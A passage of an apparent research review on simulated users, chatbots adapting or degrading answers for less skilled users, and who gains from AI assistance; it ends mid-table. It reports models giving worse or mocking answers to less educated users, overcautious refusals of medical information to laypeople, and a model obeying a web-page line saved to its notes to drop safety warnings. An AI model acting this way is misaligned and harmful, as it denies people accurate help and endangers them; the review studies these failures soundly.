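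Random guessing scored only 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. The stronger model in each family was less realistic. Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils by limiting what the model could remember. The model extracted a few facts from the text, then had to answer from those facts alone.

Simulated students can be too weak as well as too strong. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that role-playing models answered about 82% of questions correctly on a Brazilian science exam, where real students averaged 39%. On a set of Chinese primary-school mathematics questions, the models scored about 50% and real pupils 83%. In both cases, the models scored nearly the same whether they were playing strong, average or weak students, even when given the student's past record.

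Jiang and colleagues did better by asking the model to predict what a particular student would do, rather than to act as that student. The model describes the student from past answers, then predicts where they will go wrong on the next question. Fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the answer, such as one mistake at a certain step. For example, one student was asked for the average speed of a walk, out at 10 metres a minute and back at 15. The model predicted that the student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, when the correct answer is 12. The student did get the question wrong.

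This method produced average scores within two percentage points of the real ones on all three datasets and ranked students much more accurately. It was less useful for predicting individual answers. On the Chinese questions, its predictions of whether a student would succeed were right 75% of the time, but always predicting success would have been right 83% of the time. The method also needs a record of past answers, which a new user does not have.

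Simulated beginners may also make an assistant seem easier to use than it is. In *BEAGLE* (2026), ordinary language models playing novices repeated the same type of error in only 7.8% of runs, whereas real novices often struggle with the same error repeatedly. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports that Claude and GPT-5 models failed to play a non-expert who sometimes answers "DontKnow". DeepSeek R1 did better when it only had to choose or rank options, agreeing with human participants 67.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (72.2%).

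For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people of different ages and dialects to complete retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared all of them with the same simulated user. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively.

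To test the simulated user, the researchers sorted tasks into six difficulty levels and averaged the difference between simulated and real success rates across the levels. This error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among adults under 35, it was 13.0 for SAE speakers and 18.9 for AAVE speakers, compared with 18.9 for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans. The researchers based the difficulty levels on the simulated user's own results, which may exaggerate the errors for every group but does not explain why they differ between groups.

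Each group had about 40 people, except that there were only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each person did four tasks. The difference in success between the two American dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not.

Simulated users also tend to be easier to help than real ones. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The real people wrote short messages and sometimes complained, while the simulated users were politer and gave all the details at once. One of the simulators rated the agent more generously than people did. When the researchers rewrote another simulator's instructions to correct such differences, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

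Simulated users also don't lose interest as real ones do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model compared it with the real one. The simulated messages closely matched the interest of customers who eventually paid. For customers who did not pay, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient hardly reduced this difference between payers and non-payers. A test with simulated users like these would miss many of the people who leave because the help is poor.

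Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to see whether the same assistant still performs best. To find out whether help is unequal, the test with real people needs enough participants of each user type, including those who give up before finishing.

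## How chatbots answer people who seem less skilled

A chatbot that estimates a user's skill can use the estimate to explain things better, or it can give less skilled users worse information. Suppose a beginner and an accountant both ask how to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. The accountant gets the name of the command, and the beginner gets six numbered steps. These answers suit each user as long as both say to save a copy first. If the chatbot leaves that advice out of the beginner's version to keep it simple, the beginner gets a worse answer, even though every sentence in it is true.

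Adapting an answer changes its wording, order, length or examples but still gives the user what they need to reach their goal. Degrading it makes it less accurate or withholds something the user needs. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Same Question, Different Answers* using a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user should get whenever they are relevant, however the tone and vocabulary vary. The same omission can adapt an answer for one user and degrade it for another. Leaving out a definition saves an expert time but harms a novice whom the chatbot has mistaken for an expert.

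One way a chatbot can degrade its answers is sandbagging, which here means giving worse answers to users who seem less educated, for instance by agreeing with a common misconception. Elsewhere in AI safety, the word usually means hiding an ability during a test.

### Biographies before test questions

The best-known test for sandbagging used three models from early 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question and told the model to reply only with one of the choices. They used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

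To isolate the effect of education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with similar wording and identical hobbies. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
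| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude 3 Opus's score fell by 0.8 points with the more educated Iranian and 3.9 with the less educated American, but by 26.3 with the less educated Iranian, far more than the other two drops combined. GPT-4 showed no significant difference.

Llama 3 did worse with every biography than with none, and worse with the more educated American than with the less educated one. Low education alone therefore cannot explain its losses, and personal details may have distracted it regardless of their content. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalization can reduce accuracy more generally. Small language models playing students answered factual questions less accurately after lessons from a personalized chatbot than from an ordinary one, with an average drop of 10.5%.

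The results also depended on the biography's wording. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote six more biographies of less educated people, a man and a woman each from the United States, Iran and China. Claude answered about 92% of the science questions correctly for the Americans, 84% for the Chinese users and 80% for the Iranians. GPT-4's accuracy fell by a statistically significant two to three points for all six.

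Results on the questions about misconceptions were mixed. For the less educated Iranian user in the table, Claude's score fell from 78.2% to 66.2%, but Llama's rose from 44.1% to 50.1%.

Some of Claude's lost points came from refusals, which the researchers did not count as correct answers. Averaged over both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users and 3.6% of the time when given no biography. It sometimes said it could not answer confidently given the user's background, though it answered the same question correctly for more educated users. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users and in under 1% of those to more educated ones.

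Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that learning from human feedback contributed. People who know little about a subject may give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model can learn to give them those answers. Training might also encourage a model to refuse when its answer could mislead someone. The study did not test either explanation.

### What a biography can show

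GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies when asked for someone "very uneducated" or someone who also "speaks poor English". Language models tend to exaggerate when portraying groups of people, so some of these biographies may be caricatures. Each result also rests on only a few biographies. Asking a thousand questions with one biography measures its effect precisely, but doesn't show how much that effect would vary among real people with the same education.

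Few people tell a chatbot about their background before asking a science question. The closest real case is a chatbot with a memory feature, which can save personal details and include them with later questions. Chatbots can also infer a person's education from how they write, but may respond differently to such hints than to an explicit statement.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in more than 24,000 one-sentence answers from two open models. The models refused more often when users stated that they were Black. When requests were written in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were slightly closer to a reference text but more negative about sensitive topics such as politics and religion. The study covered race and nationality, not education, and the researchers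 composed the short phrases used as dialect cues. Still, its results show that a test with stated traits can get the direction of an effect wrong for people whose writing only suggests those traits.

### Newer models

Recent tests suggest that a user's stated education affects newer models' answers less, but other notes about the user can still make the answers worse. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gave five inexpensive models questions about 100 everyday decisions, along with saved notes about the user. Each question had two or three facts that a good answer had to include. Notes that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia made little or no difference. The test measured missing facts in free-form answers, so it does not directly repeat the experiment with biographies.

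Another note described the user as "not good with numbers" and easily overwhelmed by detailed information about health or money. Compared with notes about irrelevant matters, it raised the share of answers missing a critical fact by 7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With notes about anxiety, DeepSeek's written reasoning included a decision to leave out specific information because of the user in 61% to 78% of cases, compared with 1% when the notes contained no such description.

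A saved preference for "short, simple answers" raised the share of answers missing a critical fact in all five models, from between 4% and 16% to between 12% and 64%, depending on the model. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Shorter answers contain fewer facts. Across the models, notes about the user made a missing fact 14 percentage points more likely overall, but only 3 points more likely among answers of the same length.

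A short answer can still include essential safety advice. One user with an attached garage asked where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. Given the user's preference for short answers, Gemini replied in 23 words and still said to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. In another test, Gemini had copied into its notes a line from a web page saying that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. It then replied, "Under an eave or awning," a placement that could fill the house with carbon monoxide.

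Cahyono did not find that these omissions led to clearly worse decisions. When a language model read the answers and planned what to do, between 20% and 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what was in the notes. But that model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which a real beginner often cannot do.

In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how models reason about questions with no single correct answer, such as how to handle a dispute at work. They classified each reasoning step by the value it appealed to, such as preventing harm. Irrelevant personal details changed the reasoning of all four models tested, but education was among the weaker influences. The final answers often remained plausible, so a change in reasoning does not by itself show that the user got worse help.

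In medicine, models still respond strongly to claims of expertise. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found that the same model would give a doctor a schedule for gradually stopping a drug but refuse to give it to a patient. When the right action conflicted with the models' safety rules, they included it 13.1 percentage points less often in answers to laypeople than in answers to doctors. Some caution is justified, because a doctor can monitor the patient. But the chatbot cannot check who is a doctor, so the refusal mainly affects people who are honest about not being one.

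Chatbots can also give less information to experts than to novices. In April and May 2026, Yousefi and colleagues asked six models for advice on quitting smoking on behalf of 12 invented people. They counted how many of seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement and withdrawal symptoms, each answer contained. Five of the models included fewer for self-described experts than for novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, averaging 2.74 for experts and 4.17 for novices, while GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more. A lung specialist may not need the basics, but one of the self-described experts was a 16-year-old who volunteered at a clinic.

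All six models also named prescription medicines less often to teenagers. GPT-5.5 did so in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to people aged 40 or 68. US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, so the difference may be appropriate. The invented people also differed in their jobs and smoking histories, so the study could not isolate the effect of age or expertise.

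### Less fluent English

Writing in a second language can lower the quality of help without any biography. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied this with a dataset called FABLE, which they built from requests that real people had typed to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated the requests into English at different levels, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), on five dimensions:

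- Content, how relevant and well developed the ideas are
- Organization, how logically the text orders them
- Vocabulary, how varied and apt the words are
- Language use, mainly grammar and sentence structure
- Mechanics, such as spelling, punctuation and capital letters

FABLE contains 190,911 versions of requests for help with writing, such as drafting an email or a story. The researchers gave the same 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a clean translation of the request to judge the answer by what the user had meant.

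Answers scored between 0.04 and 0.14 points higher for each one-level improvement on a dimension. Raising the most influential dimension from level 1 to level 4 would therefore add about 0.42 points, twice the 0.21 points that the researchers associate with making a model ten times larger. They left organization out of this calculation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions.

Content and mechanics mattered most. Low content means a vague or undeveloped request, which gives the model less evidence of what the user wants. The answer can suffer as a result without the model treating the user as less capable. Poor mechanics are different, because a misspelled request is usually still clear. Some of the translations may have lost meaning, but people who checked 100 of them rated how well they preserved it at 4.13 out of 5 on average, with little difference between levels.

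The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a separate test of three models, requests with weaker organization or vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Matching a user's vocabulary can be useful in conversation but unhelpful in a writing task, since someone who asks for help with an English email often wants it to be better than they could write alone.

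The size of these effects is uncertain. The scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.55, and among requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers. The study also used artificial errors in translations from one language, and it scored only the first reply. A real user could ask again, though that takes extra effort.

Word choice can also signal limited knowledge. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) worded questions about the same medical need in both technical and less technical language. According to Cahyono's summary, users who seemed to have low health literacy received less complete answers.

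### Simpler explanations for poorer and disabled students

A simpler explanation is harder to judge than a wrong answer, because it could be what the student needs. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to explain mathematics and science problems to 200 invented students, 100 Indian and 100 American. The profiles gave details such as income, type of college and disability, but no marks or other direct measure of what the student knew.

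The researchers measured complexity with three readability formulas, which turn features such as word and sentence length into a US school grade. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalized profiles reached 2.55 grades. A single trait usually made a smaller difference. For problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. For American students, the averages were 11.33 without a disability and 10.57 with one.

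Income affected the explanations that all four models gave. Three of them also gave simpler explanations to Indian students whose schooling had been in Hindi or a regional language instead of English. Caste and race made no significant difference in most comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B reversed the usual pattern for disability by giving disabled Indian students slightly more complex explanations.

There is a good case for simpler text. A student with limited English may learn more from short sentences, and an explanation can use plain words without losing any of the mathematics. In the study by Park and colleagues, users at every level of expertise were more satisfied with answers adapted to their level, but they had stated how well they knew the subject of each question. A chatbot cannot tell from a user's low income how well they understand electric circuits, or from the word "disabled" whether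 they have dyslexia or use a wheelchair.

The models also used income even when the profile contained better evidence of ability. Students at the Indian Institutes of Technology have passed a highly competitive entrance exam, but low- and middle-income students there from disadvantaged castes received explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than their richer, higher-caste classmates did.

Gupta and colleagues show how a simplified explanation can fail to reach the answer. They asked for the phase angle in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor, and limited each explanation to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. A high-income student from a big city received an explanation at grade level 18.66 that reached the answer, 60 degrees. A disabled, low-income student from a rural area received one at grade level 8.42 that used all its tokens on basic concepts before reaching the answer.

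The example also shows that complexity is a poor measure of quality. Both explanations subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. This subtraction is wrong for alternating current, and the correct figure is about 173 volts. The first explanation still reaches the correct angle because its last step does not use that wrong voltage.

The formulas cannot detect a missing or false step. The study did not measure learning, and Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level teaches best, but their results show that the models lowered the level without evidence that the student needed it. Lowering the level is more likely to harm students when it also removes steps or technical terms they will need in an exam, and when they cannot tell that a fuller explanation was available.

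### Conversations with Bing Copilot

In real conversations, a chatbot's replies may assume too much knowledge more often than too little. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo read each user's messages and estimated their expertise in the topic. It then read only the chatbot's replies and estimated how much expertise they showed, and how much they implied that the user had. These are the percentages of conversations at each level:

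| Expertise shown by | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own messages | 63.9 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| User, as implied by replies | 25.7 | 14.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 | 1.1 |
| Chatbot's replies | 17.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 | 42.4 |

In 57.4% of conversations, the replies implied more expertise than the user had shown, and in 4.2% they implied less. The second figure is low partly because novices are already at the lowest level, so a reply can't be pitched below them. Among the 36% of users above that level, about 12% received replies that implied less expertise than they had shown.

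Underestimating users' skill was associated with lower satisfaction, but it explained only about 3% of the variation. There was no link for simple tasks, such as recalling a fact, and only a weak one for complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something. Users at all levels tended to be more satisfied when the chatbot's replies showed high expertise, but they engaged more, as measured by how much they wrote, when the replies were close to their own level.

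These data cannot show that underestimating people makes them unhappy. If the chatbot misunderstood a request and gave a poor reply, GPT-4 Turbo might have labeled the reply as meant for a novice, and the user would have been dissatisfied anyway. The satisfaction scores were also a language model's estimates from the conversations, not the users' own ratings. Palta and colleagues checked the expertise labels for 150 conversations by hand and agreed with them at least 70% of the time, but only after reducing the five levels to three.

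The labels may be least reliable for users who seem less skilled. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions described a novice as someone who may ask vague or general questions, but experts in a hurry also ask such questions.

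## Who gains most from assistance

A novice who gets a worse answer than an expert may still gain more from it, because the novice would have done so badly alone. Several studies have compared how well people of different skill levels do with and without an assistant. In some, beginners gained most and experts gained little or even did worse. In others, skilled people gained, and the least skilled did worse with the assistant than without it.

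### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and the workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies without being asked. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. The developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those handled by top performers. The assistant had to infer the customer's problem from the conversation, but the worker's goal, to solve that problem, was obvious.

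The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who did not. Managers decided who got it first, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results. Before they had the assistant, workers solved 1.97 problems an hour on average. Access to it raised this by 0.30, or 15%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking workers on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. The lowest-ranked fifth solved 0.5 more problems an hour with the assistant, an increase of 36%. The top fifth solved no more problems an hour than before, and both their share of problems solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. New workers also gained more than experienced ones. With the assistant, workers two months into the job did as well as workers with more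 than six months' experience who didn't have it.

Top workers followed more of the suggestions over time, as the others did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted the top workers, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. The developers train the assistant on top workers' chats, so later versions could have fewer original solutions to learn from.

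In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger losses among top performers in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The experiment involved 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, 2,895 of whom got an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The researchers measured skill by each worker's average customer rating, from 1 to 5, over the previous four weeks.

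| Workers by earlier rating | Effect on average rating | Effect on share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | Not significant | Not significant |
| Top fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

Some workers are in the top or bottom fifth because of a lucky or unlucky month, and their ratings would move towards the average even without assistance. The control group corrects for this only if the analysis compares each fifth with control workers who had similar earlier ratings. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, output rose at every skill level after the assistant arrived, which luck alone would not produce.

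Higher ratings did not mean more problems were solved. In the lower four fifths, customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. The assistant could improve how workers communicated, but company rules still limited the refunds they could offer. In the top fifth, repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the top workers did worse with the assistant because it disrupted their routine. Workers handled between two and three chats at a time on average. The researchers estimate that a top worker who went from never using the assistant to always using it would reply 8.6% more slowly overall and 17.4% more slowly in the closing stage of a chat. They would also spend more time away in other chats, though the evidence for this is weaker. Trusting the assistant too much was probably not the cause, since the top workers used it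 in 18.3% of chats, compared with 39.3% for the lowest fifth, and its diagnoses were about as reliable for both groups. All the workers were fairly new, so the experiment does not show how the assistant would affect people with many years of experience.

### Seeing the rope or guiding the hand

Who gains can also depend on the form of help. In *AssistDLO*, Güler, Manschitz and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to untangle a knotted rope with two robot arms, controlled through a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The researchers counted the ten people who had controlled robots this way before as experts, and the 12 with little or no such experience as novices. Each person tried every form of help with four different ropes and had three minutes per attempt.

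Without help, novices succeeded in 70.8% of attempts and experts in 82.5%. One form of help showed the rope's position in 3D in the headset but left all movement to the operator. It made novices faster when they succeeded, but their success rate was 66.7%, no better than without help. Another form kept the display, but the robot also estimated which part of the rope the operator wanted to grasp and steered the gripper towards it without disturbing the rest of the rope. With this help, novices succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, while experts stayed at 82.5%.

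The display gave novices information they still had to act on, while the guidance also supplied part of the skill they lacked. Experts already had that skill. They felt less in control when the robot guided them, and they preferred the display. Simpler guidance, which pulled the gripper towards the estimated target without allowing for the rest of the rope, lowered their success rate to 72.5%.

The guidance also depended on what the robot's cameras could capture. It raised novices' success rate from 66.7% to 100% with the stiffest rope but did not improve success with the longest one, which often moved out of view. These results come from only 12 novices and one task, and the operator still decided how to untie the knot.

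### Business advice in Kenya

Unskilled users did worse when they had to judge the assistant's advice for themselves. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4-based adviser that answered their questions. They measured skill by how well each business was doing before the experiment.

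Otis and colleagues found that the adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it than without it, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

The two groups differed in which advice they followed, though they did not seem to differ in what they asked or what advice they received. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), the weaker entrepreneurs followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. Suppose the adviser suggests a price cut, longer opening hours and a new supplier. A shopkeeper who knows her costs can see that the price cut would lose money and ignore it, while one who doesn't may start with it because it is the easiest to try.

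### Skill in using a chatbot

People also differ in how well they use AI, which is separate from their skill in the task. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied this with 26,958 English conversations between anonymous users and ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. A language model rated each user's fluency with AI based on behaviour in the conversation, such as refining a request or questioning an answer. Other models judged whether ChatGPT had failed and whether the failure was visible in the conversation, for example because the user objected. An invisible failure might be a wrong answer that the user accepted.

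The main analysis covers 20,969 conversations, after leaving out two large sets of unusual ones, such as those built on a prompt that went viral in 2023.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 21% | 14% |

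The last row multiplies the two above it. The most fluent users had far more failures in total, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but fewer that went unnoticed. Potts and Sudhof found that fluent users succeeded more often when they controlled for task difficulty, conversation length and subject. A developer who counted only complaints would conclude that the least fluent users got the best service.

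Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Someone who points out a mistake counts as more fluent and also makes the failure visible, so fluency and visible failure would be linked even if fluency had no effect on the result. The study also does not record what these people could have done without a chatbot, so it cannot show who gained most.

It also doesn't contradict the findings from customer support, because someone can be new to a job and good at using AI, or the reverse. Potts and Sudhof note that field experiments with software developers also found larger gains for those with less experience in the work itself.

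### Why the results differ

An assistant can supply a skill that the user lacks, but the user may also need skill to request help and check it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that this skill in using AI, which it calls "AI Interaction Competence", determines who benefits from AI. This competence includes stating a goal clearly, interpreting the answer and refining it.

A small model shows how the same assistant could favour either group. Suppose a user working alone succeeds with probability *q*, and the assistant's suggestion is right with probability *r*. The user follows a right suggestion with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *w*, and otherwise works alone. If the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, the assistance gain is

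gain = *r* × *a* × (1 − *q*) − (1 − *r*) × *w* × *q*

How much a user gains from assistance depends on the chance that a good suggestion helps them succeed where they would have failed alone, and the chance that a bad one misleads them when they would have succeeded. Beginners have more to gain from good suggestions because they fail more often alone. Experts have more to lose from bad suggestions, but they are usually better at spotting them.

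Suppose a novice succeeds 50% of the time without help and follows every suggestion, while an expert succeeds 70% of the time without help and follows every right suggestion but only 10% of the wrong ones.

| Suggestions that are right | Novice's gain | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +30 points | +22.6 points |
| 60% | +10 points | +15.2 points |
| 40% | −10 points | +7.8 points |

The novice gains more from assistance than the expert only if more than about 68% of the suggestions are right, and loses if fewer than half are. An expert who followed every suggestion would lose if fewer than 70% were right.

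This fits the studies fairly well. Support workers face many similar problems, and the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had learned from the best workers' solutions. It made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, which should have kept the share of good suggestions high. Running a small business involves more open-ended problems, so more of the advice may have been wrong or useless for a particular shop.

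The quality of the suggestions can also depend on the user. The chatbots tested on less fluent English gave worse answers to vague or poorly written requests. An assistant that offers help without a request avoids this problem, but it has to infer the goal correctly. Inferring the goal was fairly easy in the studies where beginners gained most, because customers described their problems and operators moved the gripper towards the part of the rope they wanted. So these studies do not show that beginners would gain as much from an assistant that had to infer their goals from actions that were often mistaken.

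The model leaves out the time and attention that suggestions take, which may be what hurt Alibaba's best workers. The studies also differ in tasks, AI systems and measures of success, so comparing them cannot prove that the need to judge advice caused the split. The rope experiment is better evidence on this point because the same people did the same task with different kinds of help.

### What people can do afterwards

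A person can do much better with an assistant and learn nothing, or even lose a skill. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared English compositions by 90 secondary-school students in Hong Kong. About half had used early text generators, and the rest ChatGPT and other newer chatbots. Weaker students got higher marks and used a wider vocabulary with the newer chatbots, which the researchers warn could hide how well they write alone. Compositions with more AI help tended to get lower ratings from human experts. The students with early generators wrote stories and the others wrote feature articles, so the chatbots may not explain all the differences.

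The best test of whether the assistant's benefit lasts is how workers perform without it. At the software company, technical faults sometimes stopped the suggestions for minutes or hours. During these outages, workers who had used the assistant for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they first got it. Workers who had used it for only one month showed little improvement. The benefit appeared among workers who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, but not among those who had usually ignored them.

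This suggests that workers learned from the suggestions, but outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise. The chats during outages may also have differed from other chats, and the researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether the worker solved the problem.

Researchers can also design an assistant to teach. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) tried this with 50 people in a racing simulator. Their system looked for driving skills that a learner could manage with help but not alone, which educational psychologists call the zone of proximal development, and coached the learner in those skills. Coached drivers improved more overall than drivers who practised alone.

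Several of the same researchers then built this idea into the assistance itself. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, estimate how much a person could learn from each situation *s*, such as approaching a sharp bend at a certain speed:

learnability(*s*) = E[*R* with assistance from *s*] − E[*R* without assistance from *s*]

Here *R* is the total reward for the rest of the attempt, so learnability is the assistance gain a driver can expect from that point on. It is low when the situation is too easy for the driver to need help or too hard for help to make a difference. The assistant compares several possible routes and picks the one with the best combination of learnability and performance. The method also reduces assistance when learnability is high, so that drivers can see the effects of their own actions.

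The first test of this method used simulated learners in Lunar Lander. They landed more reliably on their own after training with it than after training with three other kinds of assistance or with none.

They then tested it with 60 people, 30 in a racing simulator and 30 in a parking simulator. The goals, a fast lap or a parked car, were known in advance. Everyone drove without help, practised in one of three ways, then drove without help again. One group practised alone. Another used ordinary shared control, in which an automatic driver supplied 80% of the steering, throttle and braking. The third used the new method.

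In racing, the group that used the new method improved its unassisted lap time about five times as much as the group that used ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap time even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than that of the group that used the new method.

In parking, the new method had the clearest advantage when people had to park from an angle they had not practised. The group using it improved more than seven times as much as the group with ordinary shared control, though the improvement could still be small if the comparison group barely improved. The new method also led to more collisions during parking practice than ordinary shared control, which led to the fewest.

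Srivastava and colleagues estimated learnability beforehand from other novices' driving. The assistant therefore steered people towards situations that suited a typical novice, even if a particular driver had already mastered them. Each group had only ten people. The final test came within about an hour of the first, so the experiments do not show how long the improvement lasted. The researchers also did not compare people who started with different levels of skill, which leaves open whether the weakest drivers learned the most.

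## Ways to narrow the gap and what they cost

Developers can narrow the gap by changing what they train an assistant to maximize, by learning more about each user, or by giving help that does not depend on the user's goal. Each approach has drawbacks, which do not always fall on the people who benefit. Measures with smaller drawbacks include assuming a lower β, fitting the interface to the person and, in tutoring, inferring what type of learner a student is.

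### Training for the worst-served users

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the best average result. Max-min training looks for the policy with the best result for whichever type it serves worst:

average: max over π of Σₖ *p*ₖ × *J*ₖ(π)

max-min: max over π of minₖ *J*ₖ(π)

As before, *J*ₖ(π) is the expected total reward with users of type *k*, and *p*ₖ is their share of all users. The shares do not appear in the max-min formula, so a type that makes up 1% of users can matter as much as one that makes up 90%.

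In the earlier example, the assistant had to either help or ask after a user's first action. When 90% of users were experts, helping at once gave the better average score. Max-min training would lead the assistant to ask instead, because novices score 0.9 when it asks and only 0.65 when it helps at once.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treats training as a game against an opponent who chooses the mix of partners. The agent first practises with all partners equally often. The algorithm then repeatedly shifts practice towards the partners with whom the agent scores worst.

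They first tested this on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent trained with nine scripted partners, including one that always defected. These are its results with them:

| What training aimed for | Average score | Lowest score | Largest shortfall |
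|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest minimum (max-min) | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest maximum shortfall | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Max-min training raised the agent's lowest score to 3 points, the maximum possible in three rounds against a partner who always defects. But the agent trained so much against defectors that it never learned how to respond to cooperation, and its average score fell.

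### When the hardest type dominates

An assistant could have the same problem if it can do little for one type of user. Max-min training would concentrate on that type, however much the others lost. Villin and colleagues' alternative is to minimize the largest shortfall, which they call regret:

min over π of maxₖ [*J*ₖ\* − *J*ₖ(π)]

Here *J*ₖ\* is the best result attainable with type *k*. If nothing helps a type, its shortfall is zero under every policy, and it no longer affects the choice. These invented scores show how the three aims can lead to different policies when 85% of users are experts, 10% are novices and 5% have signals that are very hard to interpret:

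| | Experts | Novices | Unclear signals | Average | Largest shortfall |
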